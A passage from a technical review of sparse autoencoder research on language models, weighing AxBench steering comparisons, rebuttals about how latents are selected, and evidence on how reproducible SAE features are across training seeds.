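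Wu and colleagues tuned settings such as learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for the trained baselines, using ten concepts that overlap with the 500. However, for every method that can do detection, they picked the settings with the best detection score rather than the best steering score, so ReFT-r1 and the linear probe might have steered better with other settings. Difference in means has nothing to tune except the layer and the strength.

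AxBench contradicts Jørgensen and Hansen's more specific claim that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all latents. Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength for each method "independently for every concept", and they plot how the chosen values vary. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths on five instructions reserved for this choice. Each strength was a multiple of the concept's maximum activation, so the scale also differed between latents.

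A weaker complaint holds up, which is that five instructions are very few when most answers score zero. Suppose that at some strength one answer in six scores above zero. If the answers are independent, all five will score zero 40% of the time, making a usable strength look useless. With 15 instructions, this happens about 6% of the time. But difference in means had the same problem, so this doesn't show that the SAE was tuned less.

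### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. They first multiply a latent's decoder vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into next-token scores. This technique, the logit lens, gives the 20 tokens that the latent promotes most directly. Then they give the model a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), amplify the latent and check whether those tokens become likely. For the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they compute

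$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}.$$

Computing this output score takes about six seconds per latent on one GPU and requires no labelled data. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires strongly on the word "primary" but has an output score near zero. Amplifying it does nothing at first and then makes the model repeat "school". Amplifying a latent in layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 makes the model write sensibly about a girl's hair. High output scores mostly occur in the last third of the model.

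Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of AxBench on Gemma-2-9B and dropped latents with low output scores. They took the baseline scores from AxBench.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE rerun, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
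| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

The paper describes the result as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But at layer 31, three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 was already present in the paper's own unfiltered rerun. Compared with that rerun, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The paper also reports that the SAE reaches 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20, but that figure is relative to LoRA. ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA, and the SAE reached 87% of ReFT-r1's score.

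Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher because they drew different instructions or the judge is unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. I think their way of averaging matters at least as much.

 

AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over answers, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five answers and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer has the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction without the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method scores both answers 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score than AxBench's method, so the rerun's scores and AxBench's baseline scores aren't comparable.

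They probably lowered the SAE's score by picking each strength based on how often the 20 tokens appeared in the text, relative to how unnatural the text was, instead of using the judge's ratings. When Liu and colleagues applied both rules to the same answers on Gemma-2-2B, the SAE scored 0.105 with this rule and 0.140 with AxBench's, which uses the judge's ratings. Some of that gap is built in, because the same judge sets the final score. Even so, the rule for choosing a strength can change an SAE's score by a third.

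Liu and colleagues also tested the output-score filter with AxBench's official code, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Their unfiltered score of 0.140 is close to the 0.151 in AxBench. They compared filters by average score at each level of coverage, the share of concepts a filter keeps. The output-score filter brought no gain, and their figures imply that it did about 6% worse than no filter. Their own filter, in which a language model judges from detailed descriptions whether a latent will steer well, did 23% better than no filter. But producing those descriptions takes about 760,000 language-model tokens per latent, which is itself a large amount of tuning. They note that the null result on the smaller model doesn't disprove the gain on the larger one.

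*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that another selection rule, choosing latents by a measure of change in token confidence, raised AxBench-style steering scores on three models. The relative gain was largest on the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and smallest on Gemma-2-9B. Better selection therefore seems to help SAEs, but the size of the gain depends on the rule, the model and the scoring.

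### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replace the automatic labels altogether. They use the tags that people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, such as "baseball" on a post about baseball. They work with 11 forums and with SAEs of about 131,000 latents at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. For each forum the pipeline goes as follows:

1. Run the posts through the model and the SAE, and record the share of each post's tokens on which each latent fires.
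2. For each latent and tag, predict that a post has the tag if this share exceeds a threshold, and score the predictions with a calibrated F1 score. Keep the best of 19 thresholds.
3. Drop tags with too few posts (they set the limit at 50) and latents with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 pairs of latent and tag with the highest F1 scores.

An ordinary F1 score balances false alarms against misses, but it depends on how common a tag is, which makes scores for different tags hard to compare. The calibrated version is

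$$F_1^c = \max_{\tau} \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)},$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count correct detections, false alarms and misses at threshold $\tau$, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. The weight $w$ gives the score that the latent would have if the tag's share were $\pi_0$. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss. This favours latents that fire on little besides the tagged topic.

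For each of the 50 pairs, the model answers 20 Alpaca-Eval instructions at each of 20 steering strengths, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25. Jørgensen and Hansen cross-validate the strength, choosing it on 15 instructions and scoring it on the other five, and repeat this ten times with new splits. They steer by clamping, the variant that did worse in AxBench.

They plot their scores forum by forum and print no averages, so the comparison with LoRA can only be approximate.

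| Method on Gemma-2-9B | AxBench, layers 20 and 31 | Jørgensen and Hansen, layers 17 and 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 and 1.072 | Clearly better with Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia labels |
| LoRA | 0.602 and 0.580 | No rerun |
| SAE with Neuronpedia labels | 0.191 and 0.140 | Broadly similar, on 100 random latents |
| SAE with the new pipeline | No equivalent | About level with AxBench's LoRA scores on several forums |

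They claim that SAE steering comes close to LoRA but not to prompting. If that is right, the SAE scores three or four times as high as it did in AxBench. They could not get a similar result on Llama-3.1-8B, where steering with Llama Scope SAEs didn't work well.

Two checks suggest that the pipeline does find better latents. In the first, Jørgensen and Hansen kept the latents that the pipeline had chosen but went back to their Neuronpedia labels. These latents still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter, which made only a modest difference. The second check uses only the concept rating. Prompting scored well above the SAE with Neuronpedia labels, but the gap mostly closed with the new tags. If the tags were merely easier for the judge to recognise, both methods should have gained. Part of the narrowing could still come from prompting having less room to improve,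 since the maximum rating is 2.

They tuned the pipeline by hand, looking at concept ratings, but only on layer 32 and seven of the forums. They held out layer 17 and the forums on chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics. The results were broadly similar across forums, so the improvement is unlikely to come from overfitting the pipeline's settings.

### Whether the rebuttal creates a new asymmetry

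Holding out forums doesn't make the comparison with LoRA fair, because LoRA wasn't tested on steering towards these tags. Its scores of 0.602 and 0.580 are averages over 500 Neuronpedia labels, including the strange ones. The SAE's scores are averages over the 50 tags per forum for which the pipeline found the best-matching latents, so tags with no matching latent are left out.

This could easily matter a lot. Prompting has no latents to select and no strength to tune, and it still improved clearly with the new tags. LoRA and difference in means would probably improve too. The comparison by Arad and colleagues has the same problem, because they drop concepts with weak latents and then compare results on the rest with baseline averages over all 500.

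The new pipeline also uses labelled data, so it gives up one of the SAE's main advantages, which is working without labels. Labels alone probably don't explain the improvement, because SAE-A had them as well and did no better than the plain SAE. SAE-A also had to supply a latent for every concept, while the new pipeline could skip the hard ones. Choosing the concepts may account for much of the gain, but the two methods differ in other ways too. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the latents with the best statistical scores are often not the best ones for steering.

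The remaining differences also tend to favour the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths instead of 14 and chose among them using 15 instructions instead of five. They tuned their pipeline on steering results, whereas Wu and colleagues tuned ReFT-r1 and the probe on detection. The layers also differ, and Jørgensen and Hansen name the judge as GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another.

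This kind of selection is a form of tuning, but it is easy to overlook because nobody retrains the SAE. *MAxBench* (2026), a newer benchmark on recovering concepts, uses public SAEs and ranks every latent by how well it separates labelled examples at the best of nine thresholds. It then tries two ways of combining the top latents and reports the better one in its main results. Each of these steps searches over several options, and a baseline with fewer options has fewer chances to get a high score.

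The rebuttal makes a good case that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen latents can do. It doesn't show that SAEs steer as well as LoRA, because the two methods were tested on different concepts.

### What a symmetric rerun would need

In a fair rerun, the researchers would fix the list of tags before looking at any latents. They would test every method on every tag, using the best available latent when the SAE has no suitable one. If they want to allow skipping, they could let each method skip its own set of tags and compare scores at equal coverage, as Liu and colleagues do for their filters. They should also report every method's score on the tags that the SAE pipeline keeps, to show whether those tags are easier.

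The baselines would need the same Stack Exchange posts as training data. Difference in means could use the posts with and without each tag as its two sets of examples. LoRA and ReFT-r1 could train on the tagged posts, though they might also need examples of instructions with answers, as in AxBench. In that case, the SAE pipeline should get those examples too.

Each method that needs a steering strength should get 20 values over a range that suits it, and the same 15 instructions to choose from. The researchers should tune all methods on steering scores from the same seven forums and test them on the other four. They should also use the same judge, instructions and averaging method throughout.

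Difference in means would be a good method to try first because it needs no training. Testing it with 50 tags, 20 strengths and 20 instructions would take 20,000 answers per forum and layer, the same number Jørgensen and Hansen already generated for the SAE. If difference in means reached about 0.6 on the same tags, the SAE would have no advantage over a very simple method. The SAE would have a substantial lead if difference in means stayed near the 0.16 to 0.32 it scored on Gemma-2-9B in AxBench.

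## The case that one training run does not give a reproducible set of features

All the ways of choosing latents described so far start from an SAE that was trained once, from one random starting point. Paulo and Belrose argue that a second run of the same recipe would have produced a considerably different set of latents to choose from. If they are right, a result such as "the SAE found feature X and the baseline did not" may be true of only that training run.

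Their main experiment uses Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of its sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a layer), using 8 billion tokens of text. Every SAE saw the same text in the same order, and only the initial weights varied, so any disagreement between the SAEs comes from those weights.

### Pairing the latents of two runs

Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, the researchers first have to work out which latents in the two SAEs correspond. Paulo and Belrose give each latent exactly one partner and choose the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. For the decoders, they look for the reordering $P$ that maximises

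$$\mathrm{tr}\big(P^{\top} D_1^{\top} D_2\big),$$

where the columns of $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the decoder vectors of the two SAEs, scaled to length one. They then do the same for the encoder vectors.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best of the $n!$ possible pairings of $n$ latents without trying them all. The table shows an example with two invented SAEs that have three latents each. Each cell gives the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, then that of the encoder vectors.

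| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| a2 | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.35 |
| a3 | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.40 / 0.20 |

For the decoder vectors, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Turn each similarity into a cost by subtracting it from 1.
2. Subtract the smallest cost in each row from the whole row, then the smallest remaining cost in each column from the whole column.
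3. Look for a complete pairing that uses only zeros.

Every complete pairing uses each row and each column once, so the subtractions lower all the totals by the same amount and the cheapest pairing stays the cheapest. No cost is negative, so a pairing made only of zeros must be the best. The example gives:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| a3 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |

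The zeros pair a1 with b2, a2 with b1 and a3 with b3, for a total similarity of 2.25. (If the zeros don't allow a complete pairing, the algorithm keeps adjusting the costs until they do.) The closest latent to a3 is b1, but pairing a2 with b1 gives a higher total. The same steps on the encoder vectors pair a1 with b2, a2 with b3 and a3 with b1.

Paulo and Belrose call a latent shared if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Latent a1 is shared, with similarities of 0.95 and 0.88. The other two are orphans because their partners differ between the matchings. Latent a3 would be an orphan even if both matchings had paired it with b3, because their decoder similarity is only 0.40.

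The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reports in a blog post on the same work that matching two SAEs with 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

### How many latents recur

The first two Pythia SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30%. The January 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR in 2026 give the same numbers, although the published version calls orphan latents "unpaired". The blog post gives 53% for SAEs of the same size on the same layer of Pythia. Paulo and Belrose don't explain the difference, so it is safer to read the 42% as a rough figure from one pair of runs.

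They then trained seven more Pythia SAEs and matched all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, independently of the others, only about 1% would remain unmatched after eight comparisons ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). So some latents must recur much more reliably than others. As they added seeds, the share of latents found in only one SAE fell along a curve that seemed to level off above zero. This suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many SAEs were trained, though nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

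Gerasimov and colleagues ran a larger test, with 96 TopK SAEs of about 16,000 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. They also kept the order of the training data fixed. 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This confirms the split between latents that recur and latents that don't, but the share that don't is much smaller than the 35% in the earlier study. The two studies used different models and SAE widths. Gerasimov and colleagues also used a looser matching rule, which only requires some latent in the other SAE to have a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

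### Whether the matching rule creates the orphans

EleutherAI's post uses a cutoff of 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the latents for which the encoder and decoder matchings disagree. The similarities also form a high cluster and a low cluster, which the cutoff roughly separates. But the average similarity is 0.72 for latents on which the two matchings agree, so a good many of these must fall below 0.7 and count as orphans.

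The post also includes a test with no cutoff, which only requires the two matchings to agree. More than 30% of the 131,000 latents in a Pythia SAE still failed it. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cutoff for several types of SAE. The share of stable latents necessarily fell as the cutoff rose, but the ranking of the SAE types stayed the same. The cutoff therefore affects how many orphans there are, but it doesn't create them.

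Whether 0.7 is too strict or too lenient depends on the purpose of the match. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) takes latents from a larger Gemma Scope SAE and adds them to a smaller one. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.4 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, and more similar ones tended to make it worse. By that standard, a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to its nearest counterpart is mostly redundant, and 0.7 is too strict.

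However, a threshold of 0.7 is too lenient if the two latents are supposed to do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent's contribution from the activations of an image model, did the same with its match from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE width. The rule Li fitted to predict from cosines alone which pairs would pass required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96.

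The reason is easier to see at the layer where the SAE sits. There, the squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the first, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ measures how well the activations of the two latents line up across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li's limit of half the size corresponds to 0.25 in squared terms. With $c = 0.7$, the smallest possible value is $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, even if the two latents fire in perfect step. To get down to 0.25, $c$ has to be at least 0.87. A latent that counts as shared at 0.7 may therefore have quite a different effect on the model. Li's SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, so the pass rates may not carry over to language models, but the arithmetic does.

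The other common objection concerns one-to-one matching. In the example, a3 has a decoder cosine of 0.75 to b1, but the two can't be matched because b1 is already a2's decoder partner. If several latents could share a counterpart, and only decoder vectors counted, all three latents in the example would have one. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports an argument for using the decoder alone from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, which is that encoder vectors partly serve to limit interference from other latents, whereas decoder vectors determine what a latent does downstream.

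In real SAEs, one-to-one matching makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of common latents when they took each latent's nearest neighbour instead. Gerasimov and colleagues matched latents by nearest neighbour and checked the results against the Hungarian algorithm. Of the latents matched by either method, 97.8% were matched by both.

Both methods still compare latents one to one. If the second SAE spreads a concept over several latents, the original latent counts as an orphan even though the concept isn't lost. Gerasimov and colleagues think this often happens, because orphans from different seeds tend to lie in the same low-dimensional part of activation space.

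### What changes the overlap

Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider SAEs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports the same trend in different SAEs, where 91.8% of latents had a match in another seed at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The widest SAE also had twice as many active latents per input, which probably accounts for some of the drop. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-latent SAE from five seeds and matched 93.3% of the latents on average. Features are therefore least reproducible in the large dictionaries that researchers would most like to treat as a full list of a model's concepts.

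Raising $k$ in a TopK SAE also reduces the overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2 that the type of SAE affects the overlap even more. All the SAEs in the table have the same width.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
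| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

This helps explain why earlier work seemed to contradict Paulo and Belrose. They cite two papers, *Canonical Units* and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, as finding that over 90% of latents were shared between GPT-2 seeds. Those SAEs were narrower and used ReLU instead of TopK. Paulo and Belrose also got higher overlap from ReLU SAEs than from TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

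The older ReLU design generally reconstructs activations less well, but this can't fully explain its stability. In the table, the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 and the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 have nearly the same explained variance, but the ReLU SAE is clearly more stable. In the published version, Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK's discontinuity may be partly responsible for the difference. A tiny change in an activation can push one latent out of the top $k$ and let another in, which may make two runs more likely to diverge.

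Longer training increases agreement between runs, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of latents that almost never recur levelled off at about 8%. Good reconstruction doesn't show that training has gone on long enough. In an experiment on a small model trained on modular arithmetic, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, while agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

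EleutherAI's post suggested that absorption might explain why seeds disagree. In absorption, a specific latent, such as one for "lion", sometimes fires in place of a general one, such as one for "starts with L", and different seeds might absorb different words. But absorption increases with longer training, while the disagreement between seeds decreases, so in the paper Paulo and Belrose conclude that absorption is probably not the main cause. They found no sign of it in their own SAEs, although the available test was not designed for SAEs on MLP outputs.

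### What the orphan latents detect

The orphans would matter less if they were all meaningless. To check, Paulo and Belrose used a describe-and-predict test like the one Chanin repeated. They tested each latent on 100 texts where it fired and 100 where it didn't. The average latent scored 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Latents found in more seeds scored higher on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan, with a score of 0.865, fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to characters inside words, often in foreign languages. Another orphan, with a score of 0.91, fired on "the" and other common words in legal language. Paulo and Belrose picked these examples by looking for a high score in one seed and a low score in the other, so the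 examples show that clear orphans exist but not how common they are.

Gerasimov and colleagues give a better idea of what is typical. They found that 38.9% of explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable latents, whose explanations more often mentioned phrases. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from the explanations alone with an accuracy of 0.88. So the average orphan detects something fairly superficial, such as a word fragment or a punctuation mark.

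Orphans also tend to fire less often than other latents. In the GPT-2 SAEs, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. In the Pythia SAEs, the latents that fired most often had a counterpart in all eight other runs, and the rarest had none. Between these extremes, a significant number of orphans fired more often than latents present in every run. Neither a clear label nor frequent firing is therefore enough to show that a latent would appear in another run.

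### One seed for all of Gemma Scope

Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them privately that every SAE in Gemma Scope was initialised from the same random seed. Most of the comparisons discussed so far use SAEs from this collection. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that the decoder vectors start out random, the encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, and everything else starts at fixed values. If the seed produces the same random numbers each time, two SAEs of the same width at different layers of the same model start out identical.

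This matters for studies that match latents across layers. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope latents between layers of Gemma 2. From about the tenth layer on, many matched latents had similar descriptions, and the similarity lasted for around five layers. They took this as evidence that features persist as the model processes a text. But neighbouring layers have similar activations, and SAEs that start from the same weights and train on similar data may well learn similar latents. Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

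Another study shows how strongly a shared start can affect agreement between runs. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained SAEs on PaliGemma 2, an image-and-text model, with a new seed and a new data order. For over 99.5% of the 16,384 latents, the best match in the other run had the same index. If the random starts had been independent, each latent would have had about a one in 16,384 chance of matching at the same index. The two runs almost certainly started from the same weights, perhaps those of an existing SAE, and the new seed changed something else. Their high agreement is therefore weak evidence of what would happen from a different start.

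The shared seed probably doesn't explain everything that Balagansky and colleagues found. Pairing latents by index gave a poor match, so most latents can't have stayed close to a common starting point. The Gemma Scope SAEs also didn't all see the same data in the same order, because some training jobs ran faster than others. A shared seed may even help in studying how features change between layers, since it removes one source of differences. But showing that the features belong to the model would require repeating the matching with independent seeds. Matching two seeds at a single layer would also show how much agreement to expect when the model's activations haven't changed.

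Because the SAEs share a seed, comparing them with simpler methods at several layers does not test independent starting points. The AxBench results, for example, show how the SAEs perform at different layers, but not how much their performance would vary with a different seed.

### Claims that the SAE found something the baseline missed

Suppose a latent for some concept appears in 40% of training runs. One team trains an SAE, finds the latent and reports that SAEs discover this concept while PCA does not. A second team that follows the same recipe has a 60% chance of not finding it. Any two teams that each train one SAE this way will get contradictory results 48% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake. PCA gives both teams the same components if they use the same data.

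Similarly, a researcher who downloads a single SAE and can't find a concept in it has learned little about SAEs in general. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, used more than one SAE when they tried to detect harmful intent.

Saying that a method "found" a concept can mislead when the comparison includes a supervised baseline. Difference in means produces a direction for any concept that has labelled examples, so it can't fail to find the concept in the way an SAE can, but it also can't discover one that nobody asked about. A fair claim about discovery would have to compare SAEs with other unsupervised methods and state how many independent runs produced the latent and what counted as the same latent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, want researchers to report consistency between runs as routinely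 as reconstruction and sparsity.

Seed dependence can also affect which concepts a benchmark tests. Because the AxBench concepts come from the labels of particular Gemma Scope SAEs, an SAE trained from another seed might have no latent for some of them and could therefore score lower on the same list. The 30% figure for Llama is probably too pessimistic here, because Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which was more stable than TopK in the GPT-2 experiments.

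Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline is less exposed to this problem because it can skip tags that have no good latent. With a new seed, it could keep a different set of tags and still get a similar average score. The claim that SAEs steer well on the tags they cover would then still hold, but results for any particular tag might not replicate.

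## The case that seed dependence does little harm to performance comparisons

Two SAEs can have quite different latents and still reconstruct activations equally well or give equally good probes. If they do, a result such as "the SAE scores 0.85 and logistic regression scores 0.83" might still hold when the SAE is retrained with a different seed.

An early check in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* suggested that seed dependence does little harm to performance comparisons. Dan Braun and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small. The standard kind learned to reconstruct the activations. The end-to-end kind only had to keep the model's next-token predictions the same when its output replaced the activations, and the third kind also had to match the activations at later layers. For each kind, they took two SAEs with different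 seeds and compared every decoder vector with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE.

The standard SAEs and the third kind learned similar features from both seeds, while the end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. Yet the end-to-end SAE harmed the model's predictions about as much as the standard SAE did, while using only 27.5 active latents per token instead of 69.4. Braun and colleagues concluded that many different sets of features can lead to the same predictions.

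With only two seeds, a latent that recurs in half of all runs will look either perfectly reproducible or not reproducible at all, depending on luck. Two runs also give a very imprecise estimate of how much a score varies. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the two-run estimate.

### Which latents carry the performance

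Gerasimov and colleagues had 96 runs to work with. They took one SAE as the anchor and counted, for each of its latents, how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. If that count is $X_i$, the estimated probability that latent $i$ reappears in a new run is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

For a latent that recurs in half of all runs, the estimated recurrence probability has a standard error of about 0.05. Latents count as stable if they reappear in at least 91 of the 95 runs and unstable if they reappear in at most four. The average latent had a recurrence probability of about 0.75.

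To see which latents matter, they switched off $N$ random stable latents, or $4N$ random unstable ones, and measured explained variance and the model's next-token loss. The fourfold difference more than offsets the unstable latents' lower firing rate. Even so, switching off the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and raised the loss only modestly, while switching off the stable ones did much more damage.

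This supports the view that changing the seed does little harm to performance, because most of what drives reconstruction and prediction recurs in nearly every run. But the test measures average effects over general text, so a probe for one rare concept could still depend on an unstable latent. The test also leaves out the roughly 38% of latents that are neither stable nor unstable.

The unstable share depends heavily on the model. It never exceeded 4.2% in nine combinations of layer and width on Gemma-2-2B, but it reached 46.8% at the largest width on one layer of Pythia 160M.

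Gerasimov and colleagues also built SAEs out of reproducible latents:

1. Collect the decoder vectors of several SAEs, and skip any vector that has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the collection.
2. Estimate each remaining vector's probability of reappearing.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 most probable vectors and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. After the same short training, an SAE built from the least probable vectors did worse than one that started from random weights. The table compares the reproducible SAE with an ordinary TopK SAE on four SAEBench measures.

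| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE from reproducible latents |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with the best single latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Interpretability | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one class without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

An SAE can swap most of its unstable latents for stable ones and still perform about as well. The results have no error bars, though, and the last measure fell by 16%. The brief training also made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that less reproducible latents help a little with reconstruction. A fair comparison between a pooled SAE and a simple baseline would also count the source SAEs in the pooled SAE's tuning budget.

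### Different directions in the same plane

One explanation for unstable latents is that SAEs trained with different seeds use different directions to cover the same part of activation space. Suppose some of a model's activity spreads over a plane. An SAE needs at least three latents to cover the plane, because a latent can add its decoder vector but can't subtract it. With one seed, the three vectors might point at 0°, 120° and 240°, and with another, at 60°, 180° and 300°.

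No latent in one SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any latent in the other, so at a matching threshold of 0.7 all six latents are orphans. But both SAEs can reconstruct every point in the plane with at most two active latents. For example, the first SAE reconstructs the point at 30° and distance 1 with 1.15 units of its 0° vector and 0.58 of its 120° vector, and the second does so with 1.15 units of its 60° vector and 0.58 of its 300° vector.

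A linear probe that can use all three latents works equally well on either SAE, because a weighting of the latents can reproduce any weighting of the plane's coordinates. A probe limited to one latent may work better on one SAE than on the other. If the concept lies at 0°, the first SAE has a latent for it, while the second SAE's nearest latents are 60° away.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features chosen at random. TopK SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly, but the subspaces they spanned were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

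If the usual threshold of 0.7 applied here, the plane alone can't explain the 0.25. Two vectors pass that threshold when they are within about 46° of each other. If 20 latents were scattered at random over a plane, there would be only a 0.3% chance that none was within 46° of a given direction, so nearly every latent would have a match. Either many of the learned latents pointed partly out of the plane, or far fewer than 20 ended up in it.

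In GPT-2, the main directions of one SAE's unstable latents account for another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as that SAE's own main directions do. But the shared region's effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the vectors use, is 59% to 65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for stable latents, and two subspaces that large overlap substantially even by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises in this way.

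### Consistency as something to tune for

Song and colleagues think researchers have been too quick to accept seed dependence. They argue that the right design and training can make runs much more consistent. To compare two dictionaries with $n$ latents each, they use the pairwise score

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i, a'_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_j\|},$$

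where $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are decoder vectors and $M$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. This is the average absolute cosine similarity under the best pairing. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80 on language-model activations.

A score of 0.80 doesn't mean that the SAEs shared 80% of their latents, because the score averages similarities without applying a threshold. If every latent has a partner with a similarity of 0.80, all of them pass a threshold of 0.7. If 60% have a perfect partner and the rest have one at 0.50, the score is still 0.80, but only 60% pass. Similarly, the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama could go with an average of 0.73, if the shared latents averaged 0.90 and the others 0.65. The pairwise score also ignores the encoder and treats opposite directions as a match.

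Song and colleagues base their optimism partly on a theorem about sparse codes. Suppose two dictionaries each reconstruct the data perfectly with $k$ active latents, and each gives different outputs for different sparse codes. If the data are rich enough, the dictionaries must be the same except for the order and scale of their latents.

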